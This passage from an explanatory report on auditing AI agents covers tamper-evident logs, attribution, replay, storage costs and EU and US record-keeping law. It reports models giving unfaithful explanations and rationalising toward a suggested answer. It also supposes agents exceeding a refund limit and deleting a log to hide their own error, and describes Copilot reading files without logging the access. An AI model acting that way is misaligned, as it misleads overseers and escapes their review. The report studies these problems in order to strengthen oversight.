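| Neither | −3.2 | −3.2 |

In both models, each source has a leave-one-out score of 3 and a Shapley value of 1.5. Any method that changes the input and measures the output must score the two models identically, however accurate it is. Gradients and attention weights come from inside the model, but an attribution method reduces them to one number per source, and those numbers don't describe a procedure either.

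The shop would care about the difference, because the second model sounds like one that reads ambiguous rules generously. To test this, it could write 20 policy pages with unclear wording and count the refunds each model gives. If the models behaved differently on those pages, the shop would learn something about their dispositions without looking inside them. No test of inputs and outputs could separate two models that behaved identically on every input anyone could write, but the shop would then have little practical reason to prefer one.

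### What circuit tracing found

Circuit tracing does examine the model's internals. It uses a more interpretable approximation of the model to produce what interpretability researchers call "attribution graphs". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

In one prompt, the researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59. The graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This method is correct, but it did not match the computation they had traced. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from text written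 by people, and learned to do addition separately.

Leave-one-out could not have exposed the mismatch. Both numbers matter to the sum under either method, and both methods give 95.

A second case from the same work resembles the hint tests. The researchers gave the model a calculation it could not really do, involving the cosine of a large number, and suggested a final answer. The model's written working looked like an ordinary calculation, but in the graph the suggested answer fed into an intermediate step, so the model had worked backwards to a value that would produce the suggestion. An ablation would have revealed that the suggestion influenced the answer. The graph also showed how it did so, and that the written steps were a rationalisation.

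An auditor would want this kind of evidence about step 6, but the method is far from routine use. Anthropic's researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only part of the model's computation, and some of what they captured could be an artefact of the approximation. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. The refund call's context includes a policy page, an order record and the agent's instructions, which could easily total several thousand tokens. Anthropic's public tracing tools are also for open models, so customers who use Claude through the API can't apply them to it.

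Researchers have since tried to automate the reading of such graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (ICLR 2026) trains a classifier to predict from a graph's structure whether a step of written reasoning is correct. This removes much of the human labour, but a correct step can still be unfaithful, as the explanation of the sum was. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026) uses the model's computation to detect unfaithful reasoning text. Before relying on such a detector, an auditor would need to know its error rate on the model and the type of decision under review.

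### Does an audit need to know what the model intended?

Some researchers consider a good record of actions enough for accountability. Nian and colleagues deliberately leave the model's internal computation out of their audit questions. Kim and colleagues treat the research on unfaithful explanations as a reason to inspect commands, files and checks instead of relying on an agent's written account of its work.

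*Beyond Training* lists detecting deception and understanding the causal chain from prompt to output among the aims of monitoring a model's reasoning. It concedes that a company can achieve these aims only to the extent that the reasoning text is faithful, which current evidence does not establish. Young warns that monitoring reasoning text that omits real influences gives a "false sense of security".

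For the refund, the first position is right. The shop can establish that the agent paid €180, that the limit was €100 and that nobody approved the exception. It should give the customer and its accountants the same answer whether the model paid because of the old page or used the page to justify a payment it was already inclined to make.

Intent matters more when one action has two possible explanations that require different fixes. Suppose an agent deletes a log file that contains a record of its own error. The company needs to change a script if the agent was clearing disk space, but should probably stop using the model if it was hiding the error. The record of the deletion is the same in both cases. Neither a summary of the agent's reasoning nor its later explanation can establish which explanation is true, because a model that hid the error could also write an innocent account.

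The company can still investigate without a complete view of the model's internals. It can recreate the situation in a test environment and vary whether the disk is full and whether the log contains evidence of an error. Suppose the disk is half empty in every run, and the agent deletes the file in 18 of 20 runs when the log contains an error but in only 1 of 20 when it doesn't. The tidy explanation would then be hard to defend, and the company would know that the deletion depended on the error, which is enough to justify withdrawing the agent. It should report that dependence, with the number of runs and the conditions, and leave words such as "intended" out of its finding.

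## Can a finding be proved later from the saved record?

Suppose the shop and the company that built its agent are still arguing about the refund a year later, and a third party has to decide from whatever the shop saved. Even a correct finding is useless then if nobody can check it. For example, the trace might contain the agent's note "Refund allowed, see doc-2", while the search had returned both the old policy page and a page about delivery. An auditor who reports that the agent cited the old policy page is probably right, but can't prove it unless the shop also stored a binding, which links "doc-2" to the saved record it refers to. The binding has to come from that run, because "doc-2" could be a different page in the next one.

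### The bill payment, with and without a binding

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, measured how often language models make such guesses when they read an agent's records. They used 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agents had to write a short explanation and list the IDs of the inputs behind it. For each action, the researchers picked one value, such as an account number, and asked three questions:

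1. Does the value occur in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier files or tool results contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3". Two models received the tool log and the agent's explanation, first without and then with a table that binds each ID to a record. The table contained the row "in-3 → act-01.result", which is the saved text of the bill. The evidence supports these answers:

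| Question | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user's request contain the account number? | Can't tell, because the request was left out | Can't tell |
| Which earlier record contained it? | The bill | The bill |
| Which record did the agent cite? | Can't tell | The bill |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two readers, correctly named the bill as the cited record both times, but only its second answer was a supported finding rather than a guess.

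### Right answers that nobody could check

The third question needed the table in 28 of the 64 cases. In the others, the agent had cited nothing or no earlier record contained the value. Yun and colleagues also wrote a simple program that searches for matching text and looks up IDs in the table. The results for the 28 cases were:

| Reader | Table | Supported answers | Rightly declined | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but right |
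|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Matching program | No | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching program | Yes | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet was right in 22 of the 28 cases without the table and in 24 with it. But without the table, an auditor could not have told the 22 right answers from the four wrong ones, and a test that counted only right answers would miss most of that problem.

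Asking a second model doesn't solve this, because both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. The agent's explanation also seems to encourage guessing. In an earlier experiment on the same cases, both models correctly declined to name a cited record in all 64 cases when they had only the tool log. When Yun and colleagues added the agent's explanation and citations without the bindings, one model made 27 unsupported claims and the other made 28.

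Even with the table, each model gave 15 wrong answers to the third question across all 64 cases, while the program gave none. An auditor should therefore leave text matching and ID look-ups to a program, and use a model only for questions that require interpretation. The program looks for exact matches, so it would not match "€200" with "two hundred euros".

The cases come from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and Yun and colleagues removed the bindings themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real systems lose them. It also doesn't show whether human investigators would guess as readily as the models did.

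For the refund, the binding should link "doc-2" to the page's web address and identify the version of the page, preferably with a hash of its text. The address alone would not be enough, because the shop may since have updated the page with the new limit.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash is a short code computed from a text. Changing one character of the text changes the hash completely, and finding a second text with the same hash is impractical, so a log can use hashes to expose later edits.

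Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format for agents that works in this way. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard, and the current version expires in February 2027. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Hash each record.** The software first puts the record into a fixed layout, so that the same content always gives the same hash.
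2. **Include the previous hash.** Each new record contains the hash of the one before it.
3. **Sign the record.** The software signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This step is optional in the draft.
4. **Anchor the chain elsewhere.** At the end of the run, the software combines the hashes into one session hash. The company stores this in a separate system that allows additions but no changes, or sends it to a service that certifies the time.

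A simplified chain for the refund, with invented and shortened hashes, would be:

| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search result: policy page, limit €200 | None | 7f3a |
| 2 | Model output: refund(180) | 7f3a | c21e |
| 3 | Payment system: refund confirmed | c21e | 09bd |

Suppose someone at the shop changes the limit in record 1 to €100, so that the agent appears to have ignored the policy. The hash of record 1 becomes 51d0, but record 2 still contains 7f3a, and the mismatch exposes the edit. To hide it, the person would have to put 51d0 into record 2, which changes that record's hash, and then update the stored hash in every later record.

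Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute its links in a moment, so the links alone don't prevent tampering. Signatures stop people who don't have the key, but the shop may have it. The anchor, a session hash stored elsewhere, protects the log against the shop because a rewritten chain would no longer match it.

The anchor also matters if someone deletes an entire run. In Sharif's format each run has its own chain, so deleting one breaks no links in the others. An auditor could discover the deletion only by finding a session hash in the outside store that matches none of the shop's runs.

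### What the chain leaves open

If the chain matches its anchor, the auditor knows that nobody has altered the records since the anchor was stored. The records could still have been false or incomplete when the software wrote them. For example, if the shop's software recorded only one of the two policy pages that the search found, the chain would still match its anchor even though the second page was missing.

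Sharif partly addresses this by recommending that a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write the records, because an agent that records its own actions could leave some out. Sharif argues that an independent component has no incentive to omit actions, but this is too optimistic if the shop runs both the agent and the component and is a party to the dispute. An appendix to the draft describes a better arrangement, in which a compliance team or an outside auditor controls the storage, where records can't be changed.

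The draft also calls for some records to be written before the action they describe. For example, a record of the permission check written before the refund would be evidence that the check was not added afterwards. But the software itself fills in the field that marks a record as "before", so the field proves little. A timestamp certified by an outside service is better evidence if it is earlier than the payment system's timestamp for the refund.

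To protect privacy, Sharif's records store only hashes of the inputs and outputs, so the auditor can't read "€180" in the chain. The shop has to keep the text in another system, linked by record ID, and the auditor can then check that it matches the hash. Hashing protects short, predictable texts less well. Someone who knew the order number and the layout of the refund call could hash the call with every amount up to €500, only 50,000 possibilities, and see which one matches.

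When a company has to delete a record, the format leaves a placeholder with the old record's hash, so an auditor can still check the rest of the chain. The auditor can see that a record is gone, but has to trust the stated reason for the deletion.

Such protection seems to be uncommon in agent research. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the work they surveyed.

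### Events missing from Microsoft's logs

Commercial audit logs can be incomplete too. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's files to answer questions. According to Microsoft, its audit records include references to every file and other resource it accessed for an answer. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published in August 2025 by the security company Pistachio, reports that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without logging the access, and that this could happen by accident. A Pistachio researcher had discovered the problem that July.

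Microsoft classified the flaw as "important" and fixed it on 17 August, but did not notify customers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. Another security researcher had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test after the fix and found that the log now recorded the file (*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, 2025).

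For the period before the fix, a company can't conclude from a missing entry that Copilot did not read a file. A hash chain would not have helped, because it protects only the entries that exist.

A second case involved Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that should have produced log entries but didn't in late August and September 2025. One was switching off a log that could include an agent's conversations. Microsoft reproduced the problem and fixed it by October. In November, Datadog ran tests and found two of the four kinds of entry missing again. By March 2026, Microsoft had said its engineers could not reproduce the new problem.

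Companies should therefore test their logs regularly. The shop could carry out a few known actions each week and check that each one appears. It could also compare its traces with the payment provider's list of refunds. If the provider lists 40 refunds by the agent and the shop has traces for 39, one trace is missing. This comparison would not reveal that a file access is missing from the log, because the payment provider has no record of file accesses.

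Even a complete audit record may contain only pointers to the evidence. The common fields that Microsoft lists for Copilot include IDs for the user's prompt and the response, but not their text. Office 365 for IT Pros found the full response in a separate compliance record in the user's mailbox. A company that keeps the audit log but deletes the mailbox record could prove that an exchange took place, but perhaps not what it contained.

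### Why a rerun may give a different output

In a dispute, someone may ask the shop to run step 6 again and see whether the model still produces refund(180). The result can't prove what happened in the original run, because the same request can give different outputs for several reasons.

One reason is that applications often use sampling, which picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A developer can fix the seed, the starting number for the random choices, but this makes sampling repeatable only if the model, context, software and arithmetic also stay the same (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

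The arithmetic can vary even at a temperature of 0, when the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

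The differences came from the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result:

```
(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1
```

In a language model, the resulting differences are usually tiny. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Once one token changes, the rest of the text can change too. A single token can determine whether an agent looks up an order or passes the case to a person.

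How often this happens depends on the model and its server. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at a temperature of 0, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. Both are small, older models. The refund call should be fairly stable at a temperature of 0 if the context is the same. In the invented figures, the whole call had a probability of 82%, so each of its tokens had at least that probability and no alternative was close. The wording of the long reply to the customer is more likely to vary.

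A company that runs its own model can remove the batch effect. When Thinking Machines Lab used code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this code took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source server. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a different method, which slows the server roughly in proportion to the share of requests that must be repeatable. With that method, the shop could limit the slowdown by making only refund decisions repeatable. Customers of a commercial API can't normally choose which other requests share their batch.

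Tools and data also change between the original run and the rerun. A year later, the search would return the new policy page and the order would be marked "refunded", so the model would receive different inputs. The model may have changed too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers can put a new version behind the same model name without telling customers. They can also retire the old model.

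### What to save for a useful replay

The shop can control some of these differences if it saves enough at the time. The list below draws mainly on recommendations by Hydari and Iqbal and by Yun and colleagues.

| What to save | In the refund run | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The full context of each model call | Instructions, tool definitions, message, policy page and order record, in their original order | A rerun with another context is a different test |
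| The model and its settings | Exact version, temperature and any seed | The same name may now refer to another model |
| The raw output and the action taken from it | The model's text and the refund(180) that the software read from it | The software may have misread the output |
| Tool calls and results | The search results, order record and payment confirmation | A replay can use these instead of live data |
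| The surrounding software's version and decisions | Rules for checks and retries, and their results in this run | A retry or a failed check can change the next step |
| The origin of each text | The message came from the customer's account | A document can contain text that imitates a user |
| Bindings | "doc-2" refers to version 1 of the policy page, with its hash | A citation is otherwise a guess |

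With these records, an auditor can carry out the earlier replay comparison between the old and the current policy page.

After a commercial model is retired, the shop can still use the list to prove which page was in the context and what the model returned, but it can no longer test whether the page made a difference. It should run that test soon after the customer complains and save the altered contexts and the results with the original run. If the agent uses an open-weight model, the shop can also keep a copy of the weights and run the test later.

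## What does it cost to keep these records, and what does the law require?

Many of the replay tests described so far need the full context of the model call being replayed. The context is also the largest part of a trace and the part most likely to contain a customer's private information, so a company has to decide how much of it to keep and for how long.

### Storing the context once or thirty times

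Consider an agent that takes 30 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its context at each one. Its first model call has 2,000 tokens of context, its second 4,000 and its last 60,000. A trace that saves the whole context with every call contains

```
2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 2,000 × 465 = 930,000 tokens
```

Only 60,000 of these tokens are new. The rest are repeats, since the text from the first step appears in all 30 calls. The software can instead save each piece of text once and give every call a list of references to the pieces in its context. At about 4 bytes per token, saving the full context of every call takes 3.7 MB, while saving each piece once takes 0.24 MB. The lists add about 15 KB if each reference is a 32-byte hash.

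The table extends the calculation to 100,000 runs a day, assuming that plain cloud storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month and that a tracing service charges $2 per gigabyte received. Both prices are round numbers for illustration, and a company should substitute those in its own contracts.

| | Whole context with every call | One copy of each piece |
|---|---|---|
| Data per day | 372 GB | 24 GB |
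| Data held after 180 days | 67 TB | 4.3 TB |
| Plain storage, per month at that point | $1,340 | $86 |
| Tracing service, per month | $22,320 | $1,440 |

At these prices, plain storage is cheap by either method for a company of this size, but duplicates would make the tracing service expensive. If a service charges by the span instead of the gigabyte, the company would have to record fewer spans to lower its bill, because removing duplicates would save nothing.

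The online shop from the refund example has much less to store. If it handles 1,000 conversations a day with 6,000 tokens each, it produces 24 MB a day, or about 9 GB a year. Storing a year of conversations would cost less than 20 cents a month, so the shop can't blame the cost of storage for having no record of a disputed refund.

References are useful to an auditor only if the software can rebuild each context exactly. Agents often summarise old steps when their context fills up, and the software has to save each summary as new text. If it also stores a hash of each request as the model received it, the auditor can check the rebuilt context against that hash.

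### Storing attribution scores, or computing them on demand

Token-level scores take up far more space than the text they describe. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens from 10,000 tokens of context. One score for every pair of output and input tokens makes 10 million scores, or 20 MB at 2 bytes each, compared with 44 KB for the text itself.

At an average of 25 tokens per sentence, a 1,000-token output has 40 sentences and a 10,000-token context has 400. Storing one score for each pair of output and context sentences takes 16,000 scores, or 32 KB at two bytes each. This sentence-level table is enough for most audits.

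Computing the scores costs more than storing them. ContextCite randomly removes parts of the context and fits a linear model to the results, which takes about 32 extra passes through the language model for each output it explains. Each pass omits half the context on average, so in this example it covers about 6,000 tokens, and the 32 passes cover about 192,000. AT2 learns how much weight to give each attention head and, once trained, takes less than half the time of one full pass.

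The next table assumes that processing a million tokens costs $1 and that the company produces 100,000 such outputs a day, of which customers dispute 100.

| What the company scores | Tokens processed per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every output, with ContextCite | 19.2 billion | $19,200 |
| Every output, with AT2 | Equivalent to less than 0.55 billion | Under $550 |
| The 100 disputed outputs, with ContextCite | 19.2 million | $19 |

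AT2's training takes about 64,000 passes, as many as ContextCite needs for 2,000 outputs. A company that expects to examine fewer than 2,000 outputs before it changes models would need fewer passes with ContextCite.

Scoring on demand also suits an audit better, because the auditor can choose the test after the complaint. For example, the shop couldn't use a stored score for removing the policy page to work out what its agent would have done with the €100 limit.

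To score an output later, the company needs the saved context and output, and it must still have access to the same model. If the provider might retire the model before anyone complains, the company can score a few important actions immediately, such as refunds above a certain amount, and leave the rest unscored.

The results of a ContextCite test take up almost no space. It takes 1,600 bytes to record which of 400 sentences were present in each of the 32 altered contexts, and about 130 more to store the 32 measured probabilities. Another auditor can use this data and the original context to refit the linear model and check the scores without calling the language model.

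### The delay from recording each step

Tracing need not slow an agent much. A wrapper can copy each record into a queue and let a separate process send it to storage while the agent continues. But a crash can destroy any records still in the queue, perhaps including those of the steps that led to the crash.

Before an action with serious consequences, the software can wait until storage confirms the record. If each confirmation takes 50 milliseconds, waiting once before the payment lengthens a seven-second refund run by less than 1%, while waiting after each of 200 small steps adds 10 seconds. The shop should therefore have the agent wait before the refund and use the queue for everything else. It can measure the actual delay by running the same test conversations with tracing on and off, in random order because model response times vary from call to call.

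### Reviewing traces

Somebody also has to read the traces, which can cost far more than storing them. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour and takes 15 minutes to review a 30-step run, each review costs $10. At 100,000 runs a day, reviewing them all would take 25,000 hours of work daily.

At the price assumed above, it costs 6 cents to have a model read the 60,000 tokens of one run, or $6,000 a day to have it read every run. If the trace repeats the whole context at every call and the company gives it to the model in that form, the cost rises to 93 cents a run.

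The larger expense is checking the runs that the reviewing model flags. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a fault, and the model flags 80% of the faulty runs and 2% of the good ones. These rates are invented, and they are generous given how often models failed to locate natural errors in the tests described earlier.

| | Runs per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 80 |
| Good | 99,900 | 1,998 |
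| Total | 100,000 | 2,078 |

Fewer than 4% of the flagged runs have a fault. Checking every flagged run for 15 minutes would take people about 520 hours and cost nearly $21,000 a day. Reducing false alarms would save the company much more than using a cheaper model.

Automatic checks against written rules can do part of this work at almost no cost, and would have caught the €180 refund on the day it happened. Review by models and people can then focus on problems that no written rule covers.

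### What sampling loses

If the software keeps records of only a random 1% of runs to save money, there is a 1% chance that it has a record of the run a customer complains about.

A random sample works better for finding faults that happen often. With 100 faulty runs a day, a 1% sample contains one of them on average. The chance that it contains none is 37% on a given day (0.99¹⁰⁰) but less than 0.1% over a week. The company would soon have an example of the fault, but it still couldn't say what happened to most of the affected customers.

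The software can also wait until a run ends before deciding whether to keep it. A common rule is to keep every run that produced an error, but that rule would have discarded the refund run, in which every step was logged as successful. The shop would do better to keep every run in which the agent moved money, changed a customer's account or refused a request, and to sample the rest. It should record the sampling rule with the traces, because otherwise someone might mistake the stored runs for all the runs.

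### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, life and health insurance, education and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The second is certain products, and safety components of products, covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The recruiting software mentioned at the start of this report belongs to the first group, but a shop's refund agent does not obviously belong to either.

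The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work. Four articles matter most for records and explanations:

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
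| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 (Annex III only) |

The later dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers were originally due to comply in August 2026, but the technical standards they needed and the national authorities that would oversee them were late. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

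The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The duty to keep records is broad, but the law specifies little about their contents. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't mention prompts, links between steps or attribution scores.

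A company could save every span without any text, as OpenTelemetry's defaults allow, and claim to have an event log. Whether that is enough depends on the log's purpose. datenschutz-notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* gives the example of a system that starts to reject job applicants from a particular area. To find this pattern, the employer would need a log of at least each applicant's area and outcome, not just the times of model calls. At a bank, a log of who reviewed each of the system's recommendations, and when, can help show whether staff assess them or approve them automatically.

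Applications made of several models may also need one connected record. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, summarises draft guidelines in which the European Commission treats several systems as one if their joint outputs influence a decision about a person. If one model interviews a candidate, a second summarises the interview and a third scores it, separate logs would make the candidate's case hard to follow. A decision graph linking the three would help, although the Act doesn't require one.

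Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Six months is short for a dispute, since an applicant who complains after eight months may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the logs.

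### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a rejected job applicant could qualify.

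The article's starting date is open to dispute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone the article itself. But it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an employer might argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that nobody can use the right before then. An employer with good records has little to gain from that argument and could simply answer the applicant.

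Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The main existing right is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 86 will therefore probably matter most where a person, such as a recruiter, makes the decision with help from an AI system.

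The EU's highest court explained the GDPR right in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have changed the result.

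A company can't satisfy the court by just handing over an algorithm. In the full judgment, the court also rejects a detailed description of every step, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. A company therefore can't meet this duty by exporting a decision graph with 30 steps and hundreds of links, and someone has to use the graph to write a short explanation.

The court's suggestion comes closer to an ablation than to a heatmap. Suppose a lender's agent refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €1,900 a month and missed a payment in 2023. The lender reruns the decision 20 times under each of three conditions, with these invented results:

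| Application | Approved |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 of 20 |
| Monthly income of €2,400 | 18 of 20 |
| No missed payment | 3 of 20 |

The lender can tell the applicant that a higher income would probably have changed the result, and that removing the missed payment alone probably would not have. This is much easier to understand than an attribution score of 3 for the income sentence, which wouldn't show what would have happened at €2,400. The lender still has to explain the procedure, because the table doesn't show which other data the lender used.

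If a company wants to withhold some of this as a trade secret, the court's ruling requires it to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. For consumer credit, Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months, much longer than the AI Act's minimum. A lender that asks a language model to explain a refusal afterwards could get a plausible reason that had no effect on the decision. Replaying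 the decision with that factor changed is a good way to test the reason before sending it to the applicant.

None of these rules requires token attribution. Tests of influence can help a company explain its decisions accurately, but it could instead use a simpler decision procedure whose reasons are known from the start. For credit decisions, that may be the easier way to comply.

### Deleting what nobody needs

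The GDPR also requires an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, for its deletion. The organisation may refuse to delete data it needs to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim.

datenschutz-notizen argues that the AI Act's six-month minimum makes it easier to justify keeping logs for that long. The shop can't use this argument, because the minimum applies only to high-risk systems. It needs reasons of its own, such as the time customers have to dispute a refund. "We might want to study it one day" is a weak reason to keep everyone's messages for years.

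How a trace stores context also affects how hard it is to delete data. If every call stores its whole context, a customer's message that arrives at the first of 30 steps is in the trace 30 times. A reviewer's spreadsheet or the saved results of an attribution test may contain more copies. If the trace instead stores one copy and references to it, the shop can delete the message in one place. It must take care not to delete pieces that other runs share, such as the policy page, because that would damage those runs' records.

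These rules may change. In August 2026, Kowalski reported that the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR and other data laws.

The company's model provider may also hold a copy, but only briefly. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), says that OpenAI removes the inputs and outputs of API calls from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. He adds that OpenAI never logs this content for business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. If a customer complains about a refund after six weeks, the shop's own trace may by then be the only evidence.

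### When a court wants the logs

A court order can also override a promise to delete data within 30 days. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT and API content that it would normally have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero data retention. A developer using the ordinary API could therefore have told users that their messages would be deleted within 30 days when OpenAI was still keeping them.

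OpenAI's duty to keep new content ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the publishers. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the company would keep earlier data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. According to Lightcap, only a small legal and security team can access the retained data.

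The publishers also obtained logs. They had asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, but OpenAI then proposed to hand over only those that involved the publishers' works. On 5 January 2026, a judge upheld an order to produce all 20 million. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) explains that the judge considered users' privacy interests sincere but adequately protected, because OpenAI would remove identifying details, the sample was a small part of the total, and a court order restricted the use of the material. Lee doubts that removing such details always works, because it depends on what people reveal. For example, a customer who describes a rare illness and a small home town may be recognisable without a name.

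A company that deletes logs can also face a request for sanctions in court. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers requested sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing its ability to search for their content. OpenAI denied in August 2026 that it had violated a preservation order. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the sanctions could prevent OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations in its defence. A company that keeps only some logs may therefore be unable to use them if a court decides that it should have kept others.

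In another case, a federal judge in California ruled on 3 December 2026 that most of a attacker's conversations with ChatGPT must go on the public record, as Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports. The attacker killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. The province of British Columbia and others are suing OpenAI, arguing that it should have warned the police about her conversations. OpenAI had objected to making them public on grounds that included Canadian privacy law and a continuing police investigation. The judge allowed it to hide only one name and practical instructions for making weapons.

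The shop faces much smaller disputes, but it can't promise customers that nobody outside the company will ever read their messages. It can limit how many messages outsiders could read by deleting ordinary conversations on a regular schedule. Once it expects a particular dispute, it should stop deleting the records involved.

### Passwords, names and hashes

Traces also collect information that nobody meant to save. A tool call may include a password or an access key, and a customer may paste in a card number. Anyone who can read the trace can use these details. It is safest to remove them before the software writes the record, because a later clean-up may miss copies in backups.

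Removing personal details limits the audit. If the software replaces a customer's name with a placeholder, a rerun no longer uses the model's original input. The difference is probably harmless for a refund but might matter in a hiring decision, where an auditor may want to know whether the name affected the result. A company that stores content separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends, can keep the original text there and give most reviewers the edited version.

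Some companies store a hash of the prompt instead of the prompt. This keeps casual readers from seeing the text, but it doesn't make the record anonymous. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. There are at least three ways to identify someone from a hashed record:

- **Guessing:** Short texts are as easy to guess as the refund amounts in the earlier example. At a billion hashes per second, a computer can try every ten-digit phone number in 10 seconds.
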